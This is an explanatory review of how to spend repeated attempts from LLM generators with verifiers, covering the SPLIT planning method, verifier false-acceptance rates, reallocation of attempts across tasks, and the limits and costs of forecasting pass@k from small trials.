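On the software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, checking patches with an LLM verifier lowered the score when the system had only one attempt. A coding agent with 32 billion parameters resolved 32.5% of the issues without checking, but 25.1% when the system submitted only patches that the verifier rated at least 50% likely to be correct. The verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches, and the system had no second attempt to submit instead. SPLIT uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four onwards. Over budgets of 1 to 16 attempts, it lost 0.33 points when it allowed the verifier's accuracy to vary between issues. A fixed threshold of 50% lost 2.62 points, and submitting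 a random attempt lost 3.58.

This scoring treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. If a wrong patch is worse than no patch, as in Stroebl and colleagues' analysis, the filter could be worthwhile even for a single attempt. It loses correct patches on 7.4% of issues. If it also blocked half of the wrong patches, or those on about 34% of issues, it would be worth using whenever the harm from a wrong patch was more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

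### Moving attempts between tasks

The plans so far give every task the same budget. But if the system picks at random among accepted candidates, further attempts at a task don't raise the chance of success once the verifier has accepted one. In a simulation based on measured results from programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Success rose by an average of 0.56 points when the system could use the savings on unsolved tasks and also choose the generator for each attempt.

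Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide attempts when some tasks are much harder than others. An extra attempt is most useful on a task of intermediate difficulty, because the chance that attempt k + 1 is the first to succeed is p × (1 − p)^k, where p is the task's solve rate. The tenth attempt has a 3.9% chance of being the first success if p is 10%, but only 0.9% if p is 1% and 0.1% if p is 50%. Many published methods instead give the hardest tasks the most attempts. When the generator failed most tasks, the best published rule of this kind captured at most 13% of the gain available from uneven allocation, even though Bae gave it the true solve rates.

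Past results can show which tasks are worth another attempt. Bae used a related model's record on the same MATH problems to guide attempts by Pythia-1.4B, a small, weak model. With an average of 16 attempts per problem and a perfect verifier, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%. Without such a record, none of the methods beat attempting the unsolved problems in turn.

The benefit depends on a very low false-acceptance rate. In a separate set of runs on the same problems, the gain was 11.1 points with no false acceptances, 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 points at 5%. The gain shrinks because the system stops working on many hopeless problems once it accepts a wrong answer, so even a simple rotation has plenty of attempts left for the others. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but can also reject most correct answers. When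 Bae set several reward models to accept only 1% of wrong answers on hard questions, they accepted between 2% and 15% of correct ones. Bae recommends measuring a learned verifier's false acceptances on hard tasks before trying to reallocate attempts.

### How false acceptances rise with generator strength

A trial can go out of date when the developer upgrades the generator. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and found that the false-acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the more accurate ones almost always had higher false-acceptance rates (a rank correlation of 0.97).

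Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies emphasise different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of programs passing the tests that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, which is higher for strong models. Both can be true, because a strong model may write so many fewer wrong programs that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model solves 87% and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's.

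For reward models, much of the rise in accepting wrong answers from a stronger generator can come from keeping the threshold fixed. At the same threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than those from the 8B version. When Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the stronger model's answers higher, both right and wrong. Unit tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust.

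Zhou and colleagues found that LLM verifiers also accept more wrong answers from stronger generators. Their verifiers gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a new threshold would help. Their results show that verification can raise accuracy most when the generator is fairly weak. On 181 relatively easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered the answers from both.

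A developer who changes the generator should measure the verifier again on errors the new generator makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* warns that a verifier can be excellent at catching other errors and still miss many that its own generator makes.

### Forecasts beyond the trial

SPLIT is better at choosing a plan than at predicting that plan's exact success rate. Iyengar compared SPLIT's forecasts with a power law fitted to the trial results, a simple curve that requires no model of the verifier. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

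| What the method predicts | Furthest forecast | SPLIT | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a simulated verifier | 8,192 samples | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Software issues, accepting patches above a threshold | 16 attempts | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Contest programs, using public tests | 8,192 samples | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage, with no verifier | 8,192 samples | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Software issues, submitting the highest score | 16 attempts | 3.3 | 1.6 |

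SPLIT's largest advantages are in the first two rows, where the fitted curve keeps rising after false acceptances have stopped the real improvement. The fitted curve is better for coverage and for submitting the highest-scoring patch. The comparison favours SPLIT somewhat, because Iyengar used different versions of it for different rows.

SPLIT can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are inaccurate. Suppose it predicts 60% for one plan and 58% for another, and the true rates are 50% and 48%. Both forecasts are 10 points too high, but SPLIT still picks the better plan. The loss from choosing the wrong plan is at most the forecast error for the chosen plan minus the error for the best one, so an error that all plans share cancels out. On MATH with the simulated verifier, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, but the plans SPLIT chose were only 0.54 points worse than the best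 ones.

Without further assumptions, no method can reliably predict results for far more attempts than the trial used. In 16 attempts, a task that the generator solves once in 1,000 attempts looks almost the same as one it never solves, because both usually produce 16 failures. With 1,000 attempts, the generator has a 63% chance of solving the first task and no chance of solving the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that adding more tasks does not generally resolve this ambiguity if the number of attempts per task stays the same. For four combinations of model and benchmark from Brown and colleagues' data, the paper calculates the range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts that fit the results from 16 attempts per task. The highest rate was 1.5 times the lowest for one combination and more than 2,600 times the lowest for another.

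### What the trial costs

SPLIT's planning losses do not include the compute used for the trial. Generating 32 candidates for each of 323 GPQA questions and having all eight judges check each one would take about 93,000 units, enough to answer roughly 1,450 questions at 64 units each. Someone also has to supply the correct answers to the trial questions. The trial is therefore most useful to a developer who expects many similar tasks, and is hard to justify for a single batch of a few hundred.

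The tasks and generators in the trial also have to resemble those the system will use later. Iyengar tried to forecast coverage for a pool of 175 coding agents from the results of the oldest ones. With small trials, every method's forecast was far too low because the later agents were much stronger. Most of the other experiments use public samples from older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the losses of particular rules may differ with current models.

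A developer who wants a guarantee for the whole accuracy curve needs far more data. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculated how many answers they would need to generate to measure best-of-n accuracy on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, for every number of candidates from 1 to 64. For an unbiased estimate, 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in total, are enough. To have 95% confidence that every point on the curve is within about 3 percentage points of the true value, a standard design needs 192,000 answers, while their own method needed 79,133.

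Choosing the number of candidates may not require such precision. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median curve came within about 3 points of its best accuracy by the tenth candidate.
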